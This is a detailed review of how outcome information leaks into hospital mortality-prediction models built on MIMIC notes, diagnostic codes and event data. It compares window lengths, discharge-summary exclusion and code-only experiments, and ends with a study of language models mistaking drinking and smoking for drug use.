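### How excluding discharge summaries became standard

In 2014 Ghassemi and colleagues left out discharge summaries because the summaries "typically stated the patient's outcome explicitly". Grnarova and colleagues followed the same filtering steps and singled out this exclusion as the most important, but didn't give a reason. Jo and colleagues gave the same reason as the 2014 paper and wrote that they had followed its data preparation as closely as they could because it was widely used, so the practice seems to have spread partly by imitation. Mahbub and colleagues used the current term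 for the problem, warning that the summaries could cause "possible data leakage".

A model limited to the first day or two should not need this rule, because staff write the discharge summary at the end of the stay. But summaries in MIMIC-III carry only a date, so how researchers fill in the missing time can matter. Hashir and Sawhney assigned midnight to any note without a chart time. If that means the start of the day, a heart scan reported at 3 p.m. would be timestamped 15 hours early and could enter a window that closed at noon. A summary timestamped this way could put a report of the patient's death into the window. Hashir and Sawhney had removed the summaries and excluded everyone who died in the first 72 hours, so any effect on their scores was probably small.

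Removing discharge summaries leaves in what other staff wrote about the same events. The record of the 78-year-old man's family meeting would remain because it is a nursing note. Ghassemi and colleagues kept notes up to the end of the day on which a patient died or went home, so even a nurse's account of the death could remain. They sorted the vocabulary into 50 topics, groups of words that tend to occur together. One of the topics most strongly associated with death in hospital had "family", "care", "status" and "plan" among its top words, and they suggested that it reflected discussions of end-of-life care.

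Grnarova and colleagues could retrieve the sentences that most influenced a prediction. They printed one example, from the model for death within a year of discharge. It is reassuring, since the sentences that counted most against survival describe cancer that had spread to the patient's brain. They printed no such example for death in hospital, where sentences about comfort care would be most useful to a model.

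### Why whole-stay notes score so well

The 2014 study comes closest to a controlled comparison among these papers, because its time-varying and retrospective models used the same method on notes from the same group of patients. Using only topics from the notes, the time-varying model had an AUROC of 0.838 for death in hospital at hour 120, and the retrospective model had an AUROC of 0.944 using the whole stay. In pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the retrospective model therefore ranked about 6% in the wrong order, compared with 16% for the time-varying model. The gain was much smaller for deaths after discharge, from 0.759 to 0.783 at 30 days and from 0.715 to 0.755 at one year. One would expect this difference if the last notes of a stay often reveal that the patient is about to die in hospital.

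Ghassemi and colleagues called the predictions behind the higher figures a "retrospective exercise only", because selecting all the notes before a death requires knowing when the death will occur. They repeated this warning twice and recommended the time-varying design for use on wards. Two years later, Grnarova and colleagues treated the retrospective model as the state of the art. They rebuilt it on MIMIC-III, where it scored 0.930, and improved on it with a neural network that scored 0.963. They described mortality prediction as important for allocating scarce resources but did not repeat the warning.

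Hospital staff could not have obtained that 0.963 for patients still on the ward. The score doesn't show that the network relied mainly on outcome phrases, because death in hospital also becomes easier to predict as it approaches. A patient who will die tomorrow usually has worse blood pressure and kidney function, and more machines attached, than one who will die next month. Ghassemi and colleagues also built a retrospective model without notes, using the lowest, highest and final severity scores of the stay, along with other illnesses from diagnostic codes. It reached 0.901, compared with 0.771 for the baseline. Some of that gain may be leakage, since hospitals often assign the codes after discharge, but the final severity score reflects how ill the patient was near the end of the stay.

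Hashir and Sawhney also found that lengthening the window from 12 to 48 hours improved prediction, raising the AUROC of their notes model from 0.836 to 0.889. The AUROC of a model that used only physiological measurements rose slightly more, from 0.809 to 0.877, so longer windows help even when the data include no written opinions or decisions. The AUROCs also rose because the deaths they studied occurred at least 60 hours after the shortest window ended but could occur as soon as 24 hours after the longest ended.

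How far ahead a model predicts also affects its score, though perhaps less than the whole-stay scores suggest. Mahbub and colleagues used the same first-day notes for every prediction and changed only the period in which deaths counted. Their best AUROC was 0.87 for death within 48 hours of admission and 0.82 for death within 30 days. In the study by Grnarova and colleagues, the difference between death in hospital and death within 30 days of discharge was about twice as large, 0.963 against 0.858. The comparison is loose because Mahbub and colleagues identified deaths from a field that records only deaths in hospital. But it gives some reason to think that predicting further ahead does not explain all of the drop in Grnarova and colleagues' scores.

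Part of that difference may come from how researchers define the comparison group. In the test set of the 2014 study, 187 patients died within 30 days of discharge, and the paper's appendix lists 5,597 controls. These add up to all 5,784 test patients, so the controls must include the 627 who died in hospital. To score well, a model for death soon after discharge therefore had to rank patients who died a week after going home above patients who died in hospital, who may have been just as ill. If it always got those pairs wrong, its AUROC would be about 0.11 lower than if it always got them right. Grnarova and colleagues followed the same filtering steps, so their results may have the same problem. If so, comparing 0.963 with 0.858 overstates how much harder it is to predict death after discharge.

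These figures therefore do not show how much of the rise to 0.944 or 0.963 came from sentences about comfort care and how much from descriptions of failing organs.

### What remains in the first day or two

A short window excludes most, but not all, decisions to limit treatment. In the data of Marafino and colleagues, 14.7% of the patients who died did so within 24 hours of entering intensive care, so the first-day window covered the time up to their deaths. Marafino and colleagues wrote that terms such as "expired" or "CMO" (comfort measures only) would predict death with certainty and might crowd out other predictors. CMO is less certain than that, since 74.1% of patients with a first-day comfort-measures entry died in hospital in the data of Nyambod and colleagues, but it would still be a very strong predictor.

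As a first check, the researchers repeated the analysis on patients who were still alive at 24 hours, and adding text improved the AUROC by a similar amount. They then looked through the words available to the model and found none that indicated death or planning for it, so the model could not have relied on such words. This is partly because the design kept only the 1,000 most frequent terms at each hospital, which would probably exclude an abbreviation that appears in few first-day notes. The terms that most strongly predicted death in the model included "pupils" (as in fixed pupils), "gag" (as in gag reflex) and "ECMO", a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. The strongest predictor of survival was "extubated", meaning that staff had removed the breathing tube.

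The study by Marafino and colleagues is the best evidence in the table that early notes contain useful information besides outcome phrases. Adding words to a model that already used all the vital signs and laboratory values raised the AUROC from 0.899 to 0.922. Text also improved the score each time the team trained a model at one of the three hospitals and tested it at another, with AUROCs from 0.854 to 0.923. The gain is fairly modest, and it does not show that the model got information from the notes that the staff lacked. A doctor who has written that a patient's pupils are fixed already knows that the outlook is very poor. This matters less for research and for comparing hospitals, the main uses the team intended, but they warned that staff could game such comparisons by writing notes that inflate the predicted risk.

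Weissman and colleagues excluded 3,590 patients with documented early decisions to limit life-sustaining treatment, to make the predictions more relevant. Their preliminary work had included such patients and produced models with "even better discrimination". The paper gives no figure for the difference, and other changes between the two versions may have contributed, but the direction fits the arithmetic of the previous section, because patients whose treatment is already limited are easy to rank.

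Even after that exclusion, doctors' opinions remained influential. In a logistic regression with both coded data and text, the most predictive variable was the phrase "poor prognosis", with an odds ratio of 3.04 (95% confidence interval 1.71 to 5.40). Each additional mention was associated with roughly triple the odds of the outcome, with the other variables held constant. Adding text raised the best model's AUROC from 0.83 to 0.89. The researchers acknowledge that they did not compare its predictions with how "obvious" the prognosis might have been to a clinician, and that a model based on biased text could reinforce clinicians' attitudes.

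The 0.89 is also a score for predicting a combined outcome, either death or at least seven days in intensive care. Of the 5,504 admissions with that outcome, 4,564 involved at least seven days in intensive care, and only 940 qualified through death alone. The model's inputs also included the total number of words in the notes, which had a median of 1,410 for patients with the outcome and 899 for the others. The researchers supplied this length deliberately, whereas Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez's network had picked up on it by accident.

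Mahbub and colleagues excluded patients who died during the 24 hours from which they took notes. The words they report as most indicative of death describe illness rather than decisions about care, and include "herniation" (brain tissue forced out of place by pressure), "unresponsive", "metastatic" and "hemorrhage". Several medical language models had learned their general vocabulary from MIMIC notes, possibly including notes of patients in the test set, so Mahbub and colleagues chose one trained on published articles. The other studies do not address this kind of leakage. A simple word-weighting method predicted death within 48 hours better than the chosen model, with an AUROC of 0.864 against 0.837.

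### Dropping the last 12 hours

Waudby-Smith and colleagues studied 27,477 patients and asked whether the tone of nursing notes helps to predict death within 30 days of admission. They excluded notes from the last 12 hours of life "to reduce a potential skewness in the sentiment", which is close to a concern about leakage, though they don't call it that. Siddiqui and colleagues studied later patients at the same Boston hospital and found that the median time from a do-not-resuscitate decision to death was under 12 hours in every racial group. A 12-hour cut would remove everything written after about half of such decisions, but it would leave notes that discuss the other half, some of them written days before death.

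The cut also depends on the time of death, so survivors lose no notes, while patients who die lose their final ones.

The method picked up almost nothing from outcome phrases. The software looks up adjectives and adverbs in a general English dictionary, scores each from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), and averages the scores. One of the published notes records that the family, aware of the patient's "grim" condition, had asked for comfort measures only. The software scored "aware" at 0.25, "grim" at −1 and "only" at 0, for an average of −0.25. Without "only", the average would have been −0.375, so the most revealing phrase in the note made it look slightly less negative. Adding tone to a severity score, sex and type of unit raised the AUROC from 0.809 to 0.819, a small gain that probably owes little to explicit statements about comfort care. A more capable language model given the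 same notes could have used the phrase directly.

### A 2026 model that used discharge summaries

Falcone and colleagues used discharge summaries, which researchers usually exclude. Their data came from MIMIC-IV, whose note module contains only discharge summaries and radiology reports. They predicted death during the stay or within 30 days of discharge. When a patient died in hospital, staff would have completed the summary after the death, so using it breaks the "no time machine" rule. Their best model, a random forest (an average over many decision trees), had an AUROC of 0.940.

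The team showed partial awareness of leakage. They removed total length of stay in intensive care "to reduce the risk of temporal leakage", along with the date of death and other timestamps, and fitted the text-processing steps only on training notes. They also state that they did not use an early observation window and that the task is retrospective. The limitations they list are how they filled in missing values, the possibility that one patient's admissions fell on both sides of the split, the restriction to intensive-care patients and the manual choice of variables. They do not mention that a summary may report the death. They even call the texts "unstructured admission notes" in the abstract's conclusion, and they anticipate early-warning systems in the discussion.

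The summaries probably do not explain the high score. The team cut each summary to its first 512 tokens (words or parts of words), which would usually cover the opening sections and leave out the patient's condition and destination at discharge. They converted the text to a list of numbers, sorted the lists into four clusters, and gave the random forest only the cluster number from each summary. The death rates in the clusters were 4.4%, 6.9%, 7.2% and 8.1%. If the clustering had picked up statements that the patient had died, at least one cluster should have had a far higher rate. Ranking patients by their cluster's death rate gives an AUROC of only about 0.57, calculated from the published counts.

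The random forest had an AUROC of 0.907 without text. Adding both the clusters and severity scores raised it to 0.940, so the increase does not measure what the notes contributed. The clusters accounted for 5% of the total SHAP attribution. If information from late in the stay did inflate the score, it more likely came through the coded data, which had no early cut-off.

Another problem with the 0.940 is that the reported scores do not seem to come from the test set described. According to the paper, patients survived in 92% of the 300 test admissions, and the random forest correctly identified 88.7% of survivors and 87.8% of deaths. About 99% of its predictions of survival should then have been correct, but the paper reports 92.5%, which would fit a test set in which only about 63% survived. The paper also gives the size of the cohort as about 180,000 records in one place and 918 admissions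 in another. These inconsistencies make the 0.940 weak evidence about anything, including leakage.

### Language models of 2025 and 2026

Recent studies differ most in their intended prediction time. *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction*, described earlier, uses a fixed early window, with notes and vital signs from the first 48 hours. *BRIDGE* is stricter and gives the language model only the admission note.

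Several other models predict at discharge. They can legitimately use the discharge summary if the patient left alive and the summary was already finished. Zijiang Yang (2026), in *Enhance the after-discharge mortality rate prediction via learning from the medical notes*, excluded patients whose discharge location was "DEAD/EXPIRED" and predicted survival for the remaining 6,365 at 15, 30, 60 and 365 days after discharge, using notes that include the summaries. This exclusion removes the most obvious form of leakage, but the summaries may still show that a patient was going home or to a hospice to die.

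*CURA* (2026), which also predicts death from discharge summaries, removes any stay whose summary has a timestamp during or after a death in hospital. The paper reports that a small sample of those summaries mainly documented the death itself. The filter is sensible, and it excludes the patient as well as the note. But it depends on accurate timestamps, so a summary timestamped before the death will pass even if a doctor finished it afterwards.

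Scores for predicting deaths after discharge tend to be low. *Applications of generative artificial intelligence in outcome prediction in intensive care medicine*, a 2025 review, describes a test in which GPT-4 used discharge notes to predict death within 30 days of leaving hospital. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100%, was 32.2%, compared with 28.9% for the best conventionally trained model. The review also reports an F1 of 86% for GPT-4 Turbo in another study that predicted mortality from medical notes. The difference between the two studies is not evidence of leakage, because F1 is much easier to raise when deaths are common, as they appear to have been in the second study. The review describes the 86% as 76% better than random guessing, which implies that guessing scored about 49%. Guessing scores that high only when close to half the patients in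 the test die.

Some recent work still assumes that a discharge note is safe to use once parts of it are removed. *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction* (2026) tests language models on hospital records and deletes everything from the first heading such as "Discharge Disposition" or "Discharge Diagnosis" onwards. It keeps the "Brief Hospital Course" section, in which doctors recount what happened during the stay. The deletion mainly targets diagnoses. It would not be enough for a mortality model, because a move to comfort care is the kind of event that a hospital course describes.

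*ClinicRealm*, a benchmark that compares language models with conventional methods on MIMIC notes, makes the purpose of each test clearer than most papers do by separating prospective prediction from "retrospective document classification". A model that identifies deaths from finished records is doing the second, and can do it very well without being able to forecast anything. If the papers of the 2010s had used these labels, fewer readers would have compared 0.96 with 0.85 as if they measured the same skill.

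### Other differences between the studies

Even among models with similar windows, the patients differ. About 6.5% of patients in Hashir and Sawhney's cohort died in hospital, compared with 13.8% in Grnarova and colleagues' cohort, although both used MIMIC-III. Hashir and Sawhney excluded anyone who died within 72 hours or moved between units, while Grnarova and colleagues kept only patients with a single admission. Mahbub and colleagues used each patient's last admission, and Waudby-Smith and colleagues used the first. *Mortality prediction for ICU patients with mental disorders using large language models* restricts the population further. AUROC depends on which patients are left to rank, though not directly on how common death is, and removing early deaths may remove some of the easiest cases to predict.

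Windows of the same length can also cover different stages of an illness, because studies start them at different points. Weissman and colleagues counted their 48 hours from admission to hospital, regardless of how much of that time the patient spent in intensive care. Marafino and colleagues counted 24 hours from entry to the intensive-care unit, by which point some patients would already have been on a ward for days.

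Changing only the model can move the score as much as changing the window. On identical notes, Grnarova and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.930 for death in hospital with two older methods and 0.963 with their network. The same network scored only 0.682 for death within 30 days of discharge, but training it to also predict the outcome from each sentence separately raised this to 0.858. This gain of 0.176 is larger than the difference between the time-varying and retrospective models of 2014, although the available notes were the same. Measuring leakage requires experiments that keep the patients and the model the same and vary only the notes.

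## Experiments that measure how much leakage raises the score

When researchers kept the prediction method fixed but extended its input from the first day or two of a stay to the whole stay, the AUROC rose by 0.03 to 0.19. These experiments don't show how much of the rise comes from phrases that reveal the outcome, because patients also become easier to rank as the end of their stay approaches. The clearest case of leakage comes from an experiment in which the models' only input was diagnostic codes.

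### Models given only diagnostic codes

ICD codes are a standard list of diagnoses and circumstances. Hospitals assign them mainly for billing and finalise them only after discharge. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (2025), Ramadan, Liu and colleagues tested how well these codes alone predict death in the same stay. They used 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV, of which 8,417 (2.0%) ended in death, and excluded vital signs, laboratory values and drugs.

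All three models ranked patients almost perfectly. The AUROC was 0.976 for logistic regression, 0.971 for a random forest, and 0.973 for XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. According to Ramadan and colleagues, these scores were higher than those of published models that used the same data and many more kinds of input. The team had split the admissions by date and removed from the test set any patient who also appeared in the training set. Neither step could expose the leakage, because both sets contained the late codes.

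The table lists some of the most influential codes. A dash means that the code was not among the model's top 20.

| Code | Odds ratio in logistic regression (95% interval) | Rank in random forest | Rank in XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding under the skull with deep coma | 390 (29 to 5,284) | – | – |
| Cardiac arrest | 220 (160 to 302) | 12 | 3 |
| Brain death | 113 (13 to 948) | – | – |
| Encounter for palliative care | 98 (83 to 116) | 1 | 4 |
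| Do not resuscitate | – | 2 | 1 |
| Acute respiratory failure | – | 4 | 2 |
| Superficial injury of the cornea | – | – | 17 |

The palliative care code has an odds ratio of 98, which would raise a patient's risk from 1% to about 50%. Brain death is legally death in the United States, so the brain death code is equivalent to the label. The codes for palliative care and "do not resuscitate" record decisions. So does XGBoost's 13th most important code, which means that a procedure did not go ahead because of the patient's decision.

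The corneal injury code stands out because a scratched eye is not fatal. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians record such minor problems when a patient is stable, which would make the code a documentation artefact that indicates low risk. But unconscious patients also get corneal injuries, so the code could instead indicate high risk. XGBoost's importance score cannot settle this because it has no sign to show whether the code raised or lowered the predicted risk. Some other surprising associations may be due to chance. Acute sinusitis had an odds ratio of 37, with an interval from 12 to 112, and the team describes such entries as rare diagnoses that were more common among the patients who died in this dataset.

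The experiment does not measure how much the codes inflate a score, because the team did not train a comparison model without the late codes. Staff know about some coded conditions from the start, such as a ruptured aneurysm or long-standing kidney disease, and a model could legitimately use those codes if it had them in time. The mix of patients also raised the score. Only 2.0% of patients died, so many of the survivors were probably never in much danger and were easy to rank below people who were dying.

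### How many studies use such codes

Ramadan and colleagues also checked how often researchers use codes in this way. In November 2024 they searched Google Scholar for prediction models built on MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV, sorted the results by citations per year, and worked down the lists until they had 50 studies for each database. Of these 100 studies, 92 predicted something that happened during the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40.2%) used that admission's ICD codes as inputs, although the documentation of both databases warns against doing so.

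The 40.2% figure describes much-cited work on one hospital's data. It does not estimate the rate for the whole field, because the team did not sample at random or look at other databases. They suspect that the practice is at least as common with private hospital data, which outsiders cannot check, but acknowledge that they have no evidence for this. The review also counted every use of the codes equally, so a model that uses them only to record diabetes counts the same as one that uses "brain death". Nobody retrained the 37 models without codes to see how far their scores would fall.

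The flag that marks a diagnosis as present on admission does not prevent leakage, because coders add it after they assign the codes, and neither the flag nor the codes exist at the prediction time. Codes from earlier admissions are safer, provided that nobody has since edited them in a dispute with an insurer.

### Why the result bears on notes

According to MIMIC-IV's documentation, trained staff assign these diagnosis codes after reading the signed notes. If a stay has a code for palliative care, someone will normally have written about palliative care during it, so a text model with all the notes has access to the same information in its original wording.

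The figure of 0.976 applies less directly to models that read notes. A coder has already found the relevant statement and reduced it to a yes-or-no entry, whereas a text model has to find it among thousands of words and distinguish "discussed palliative care" from "moved to palliative care". Researchers can also leave out late notes because notes have timestamps, though imperfect ones, while MIMIC's codes have none. A model trained on the codes is therefore most like a text model that has the discharge summary, and its score provides little evidence about a text model limited to notes from the first day.

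### Coded events at 48 hours and over the full stay

Laboratory results, drugs and other coded events have recorded times, so researchers can vary where the input ends. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath did this in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*. They used data from MIMIC-IV and from eICU, a database from 208 American hospitals, but no notes. A neural network turned each event into 384 numbers. They averaged each number over all of a patient's events and used logistic regression to predict death in hospital from the 384 averages.

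They also tried two other inputs for the logistic regression. One was a set of 3,072 features that a sparse autoencoder produced from the 384 numbers. Only 16 of these features are active for any one event, which makes them easier to interpret. The simplest input was a count of each type of event, scaled for the length of the record.

| Database | Input to the logistic regression | AUROC, first 48 hours | AUROC, full stay | Rise |
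|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | Autoencoder features | 0.871 | 0.998 | 0.127 |
| eICU | Network's own numbers | 0.880 | 0.967 | 0.087 |
| eICU | Event counts | 0.827 | 0.855 | 0.028 |
| MIMIC-IV | Autoencoder features | 0.836 | 0.997 | 0.161 |
| MIMIC-IV | Network's own numbers | 0.914 | 0.975 | 0.061 |
| MIMIC-IV | Event counts | 0.864 | 0.945 | 0.081 |

Sainsbury and colleagues attribute the higher scores to events near the end of a stay, such as comfort-care orders, withdrawal of treatment and the laboratory patterns seen in dying patients. They label the full-stay results as contaminated and report them only for transparency.

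The near-perfect scores may instead come from a marker for death itself, which the event sequences can contain. The paper states that the event counts exclude this marker but doesn't mention excluding it from the other two inputs. If the marker stayed in, a single autoencoder feature active only for that marker would separate the deaths from the survivors almost perfectly. The event counts would then best estimate what the other late events contribute, which is 0.028 in eICU and 0.081 in MIMIC-IV.

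Results from a third database, of outpatients, fit this explanation. When the full record replaced one year of data, the score with autoencoder features rose from 0.697 to 0.929, while the score with event counts fell from 0.785 to 0.767. The two tests included only 41 and 53 deaths, so these scores are imprecise, but genuine late events would be unlikely to help one input so much and the other not at all.

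Whatever the cause, including the late data changed which input scored best. In both databases, the autoencoder features came first over the full stay, but the network's own numbers came first at 48 hours. In MIMIC-IV, the autoencoder features did worse at 48 hours than plain event counts. A researcher who had only the full-stay results for MIMIC-IV would therefore have picked the worst of the three inputs for predicting at hour 48.

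The team calls the 48-hour window "leakage-safe", but it may still allow some leakage. Their description of the windows does not mention excluding patients who died within 48 hours, and for those patients the window covers the whole stay. The window would also still include decisions to limit treatment made in the first two days.

### The same text method with longer windows

Hsu, Karnwal and colleagues (2020) ran the closest equivalent for notes in *Characterizing the Value of Information in Medical Notes*. They trained the same methods on MIMIC-III notes from the first 24 hours, the first 48 hours and the whole stay, always leaving out discharge summaries. The methods included logistic regression and a neural network that averages the embeddings of all the words in a patient's notes. They repeated this with 767 types of coded data, such as vital signs, laboratory results and fluids, but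 no diagnostic codes.

| Input | Method | First 24 hours | First 48 hours | Whole stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Logistic regression | 0.754 | 0.794 | 0.935 |
| Notes | Averaging network | 0.767 | 0.810 | 0.953 |
| Coded data | Logistic regression | 0.892 | 0.902 | 0.982 |
| Coded data | Averaging network | 0.837 | 0.890 | 0.976 |
| Both | Logistic regression | 0.891 | 0.903 | 0.983 |
| Both | Averaging network | 0.850 | 0.888 | 0.978 |

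Using notes alone, logistic regression put about 25% of pairs in the wrong order with the first day's text and 6.5% with the whole stay's. Most of the improvement came after the second day. This is even clearer in the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages a model's precision over all levels of recall. It was 0.288 at 24 hours, 0.292 at 48 hours and 0.745 over the whole stay. A random ranking would score about 0.12, the share of patients who died.

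Hashir and Sawhney found a larger gain from adding the second day. Their notes model's score on the same measure rose from 0.333 at 24 hours to 0.385 at 48 hours, although a smaller share of their patients died. The gain may have been larger partly because their longer window ended closer to the earliest deaths.

The window length was not the only thing that varied in the comparison by Hsu and colleagues. They fitted a new model for each window, and the number of admissions grew from 42,271 to 48,262 as the window lengthened. That increase is probably too small to explain a 0.18 rise in the score.

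It would be natural to blame the rise on outcome phrases in late notes, but the coded data improved as well. At first sight they improved less, by 0.090 for logistic regression compared with 0.181 for notes. A score of 0.892 has much less room to rise than one of 0.754, though, so subtracting AUROCs is misleading. A fairer comparison assumes that the model's scores follow a normal distribution among patients who died and another, equally wide, among survivors. If the averages of the two groups are $d$ standard deviations apart, then

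$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For logistic regression, using the whole stay instead of the first day increases $d$ by 1.17 with notes (from 0.97 to 2.14) and by 1.22 with coded data (from 1.75 to 2.97). For the averaging network, the increases are 1.34 and 1.41. On this scale, the notes gained no more from the later days than the coded data did.

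Late notes also added almost nothing to late coded data, which already contained most of the same information about who died. With data from the whole stay, logistic regression scored 0.982 on coded data alone and 0.983 on coded data and notes together.

That does not rule out leakage in the notes, because the coded data may reflect the same decisions. Hsu and colleagues summarised each type of measurement over several parts of the stay, including its last tenth, and counted how many measurements staff had taken. The last tenth of a fatal stay can include blood pressure readings taken when the patient was already dying. Staff also tend to stop routine measurements once a patient moves to comfort care, so the counts could indicate that decision without any text.

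In another test, the researchers kept a trained 24-hour model fixed and changed only the text it received. The model predicted better from the "assessment and plan" section of the last physician's note than from all the notes together. The most useful sentences in that note were those least like earlier notes. The researchers suggest this may be because these sentences report new developments related to the "impending death". A doctor would use the plan both to record a move to comfort care and to summarize the patient's illness, and the experiment did not separate the two.

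### How far the score rises without notes

An AUROC can rise steeply towards the end of a stay even when the model uses no text. In *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework*, Pardo, Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested a neural network that predicts death in intensive care from 48 hours of data. Its 16 inputs include blood pressure, measures of organ function, age and doses of blood-pressure drugs. The team excluded patients with orders to limit life support where the databases recorded such orders.

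The network was trained on the last 48 hours of each stay. The team then moved this 48-hour window back in steps, without retraining, until it ended 72 hours before the patient died or left intensive care. They did this in MIMIC-IV, eICU, and databases from Amsterdam and Bern.

| End of the window | MIMIC-IV | eICU | Amsterdam | Bern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At death or discharge | 0.965 | 0.955 | 0.974 | 0.986 |
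| 6 hours before | 0.938 | 0.920 | 0.944 | 0.910 |
| 12 hours before | 0.907 | 0.898 | 0.921 | 0.852 |
| 24 hours before | 0.883 | 0.868 | 0.906 | 0.824 |
| 48 hours before | 0.842 | 0.820 | 0.825 | 0.767 |
| 72 hours before | 0.789 | 0.768 | 0.772 | 0.729 |

In MIMIC-IV, the AUROC was 0.176 higher at the end of the stay than three days earlier. Logistic regression gained about as much from late notes in the experiment by Hsu and colleagues, though the two designs differ too much for an exact comparison.

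Pardo and colleagues examined why the score rises and found that patients who went on to die already had high predicted risks in the earliest windows. On average, those risks stayed roughly flat for the next week or two, while the predicted risks of survivors fell as they recovered. The network's task near the end of the stay is therefore the easy comparison that Sherman and colleagues described, between patients who are still very ill and patients who are about to leave.

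The table probably exaggerates how fast the prediction deteriorates. The network had never trained on earlier windows, so a model built for early warning might do better at 72 hours. The set of patients also changes, because only long stays have a window that ends three days before the end, and the MIMIC-IV test set shrinks from 6,232 stays to 2,183. The inputs reflect treatment as well as physiology. Staff set the drug doses and decide who stays on a ventilator, so some of their decisions could reach the network despite the exclusions.

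A high score at the end of the stay did not give staff much notice either. The team's display combines the network with a second one that predicts discharge, and puts each patient into one of four categories. For 54% to 85% of patients who died, depending on the database, the display never settled on "dead within 48 hours". When it did, the median warning was one to four hours. Pardo and colleagues attribute this to fixed thresholds on poorly calibrated probabilities, and say recalibration might or might not recover a useful warning time.

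### Comparisons still missing for notes

No one seems to have published an experiment that trains the same text model to predict death in hospital with and without discharge summaries. Researchers have excluded the summaries for more than a decade, for good reasons, but have not measured how much difference this makes. There also seems to be no published experiment that cuts off the same patients' notes at several times before death, as Pardo and colleagues did with physiological data. Martin-Loeches and Cai want studies to report results without the final 24 and 48 hours as standard.

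One study, by Yang, comes close to measuring the effect of leakage in models that predict death after discharge in patients with kidney failure. The three most important inputs to an XGBoost model were age and the words "hospice" and "dnr". Adding notes to basic details such as age and insurance raised the AUROC of a random forest for death within 30 days from 0.59 to 0.68. But Yang did not run the models without those two words, so their share of the gain is unknown. Neither word is close to decisive on its own. For example, 36.67% of patients with "hospice" in their notes were alive 30 days later.

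Other experiments remove patients instead of words. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (2023), which uses coded data, repeats its evaluation after excluding patients on comfort measures only. This tests whether a score can rank the remaining patients, which is closer to the task of an early warning score, but it does not show how much the information about comfort care contributed to performance. Excluding these patients can also remove most of the deaths, as it would have in the Boston study by Siddiqui and colleagues. In addition, nobody can know on the first day which patients will later move to comfort care.

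There is just as little evidence for models that predict discharge. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) and *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* both say that earlier studies focused on accuracy and rarely checked whether the signals a model had learned were valid at prediction time. Some researchers mask phrases suspected of leakage instead of cutting the notes short.

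Martin-Loeches and Cai acknowledge a drawback of cutting off the last day or two of notes. In a stay that ends in death, this is also when a clinically important mismatch between the notes and the patient's measurements is most likely. A lower score without those hours could therefore mean that the model had lost either outcome phrases or real signs of deterioration. Cutting off the coded data at the same times, for the same patients, would help to distinguish these explanations. If the score from notes fell much faster than the score from measurements as the cut-off moved earlier, written decisions would be the likelier explanation.

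## Experiments on trigger words, writing habits and clinicians' behaviour

A model can learn shortcuts even from notes that don't state the outcome. It may infer drug use from a mention of alcohol, or a higher risk of death from the hour of a blood test. These cues appear from the first day of a stay, so excluding later notes doesn't remove them. To study them, researchers change one detail of a note and compare the model's outputs, or train a model on the suspected cue alone.

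### Drinking and smoking mistaken for drug use

In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested language models on the social history sections of MIMIC-III notes, where staff record patients' habits, work and living conditions. The models had to find any mention of drugs and then decide whether the patient used drugs currently, had used them in the past, or had no recorded use. The text contained all the information required, so the models did not need to guess from the patient's other habits.

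The team measured the false-positive rate, the share of notes without recorded drug use for which the model still reported current or past use. Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, made this error in 66.2% of notes that recorded drinking and 28.8% of those that did not. For smoking, the rates were 61.1% and 29.8%. The rate was 73.3% in notes that recorded both.

Drinkers' notes may differ from other notes in more than the mention of alcohol, so the team deleted those mentions and ran the models again. Llama's error rate on drinkers' notes fell to 55.2%. Across the five set-ups tested this way, the drop ranged from 5.5 to 13.8 percentage points, so the mentions cause some of the errors, but they do not explain most of the gap between drinkers' notes and other notes. Llama still got 25.2% of the other notes wrong after the deletion, so its gap shrank only from 37 points to 30.

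Some of the remaining difference may come from smoking, which many drinkers' notes also record. The team did not report a test with mentions of both habits deleted. The deletions may also have left misleading fragments. The trigger labelled in the dataset is the single word "alcohol", and deleting only that word turns "occasionally uses alcohol" into "occasionally uses".

The team then tried three changes to the prompt, the instructions given to the model. First, they told the model to work step by step and explain its reasoning before answering. Second, they told it to extract only what the note states and never to assume that one behaviour implies another. Third, they raised the number of worked examples from three to as many as eight. The table gives false-positive rates in per cent, including those for a smaller Llama model before and after fine-tuning on notes of this kind.

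| Model | Set-up | Drinking recorded | Not recorded | Smoking recorded | Not recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | No examples | 66.2 | 28.8 | 61.1 | 29.8 |
| | Three examples | 48.3 | 11.7 | 36.4 | 18.0 |
| | Step-by-step reasoning | 33.8 | 6.8 | 25.9 | 10.7 |
| | Warning | 40.7 | 5.4 | 29.6 | 11.2 |
| | Up to eight examples | 45.5 | 10.8 | 30.2 | 20.0 |
| Med42-70B (adapted for medicine) | Three examples | 66.9 | 16.2 | 57.4 | 19.5 |
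| | Step-by-step reasoning | 48.3 | 6.8 | 35.2 | 13.7 |
| | Warning | 62.8 | 16.7 | 53.1 | 18.5 |
| | Up to eight examples | 63.4 | 15.8 | 50.6 | 18.0 |
| Qwen-72B | Three examples | 62.8 | 46.8 | 53.1 | 53.2 |
| | Step-by-step reasoning | 29.0 | 19.8 | 23.5 | 17.1 |
| | Warning | 34.4 | 22.1 | 32.1 | 25.9 |
| | Up to eight examples | 36.6 | 26.1 | 33.3 | 29.3 |
| Llama-8B | Before fine-tuning | 73.1 | 37.4 | 74.1 | 33.7 |
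| | After fine-tuning | 32.4 | 12.2 | 36.4 | 7.3 |

The prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning worked best for nearly every group of notes. Sakib and colleagues compare it with the prompt that had no examples, and Llama's error rate on drinkers' notes falls from 66.2% to 33.8%. This comparison overstates the effect of reasoning, because the step-by-step prompt also contained three examples, which alone had lowered the rate to 48.3%. Reasoning accounts for a little under half of the improvement.

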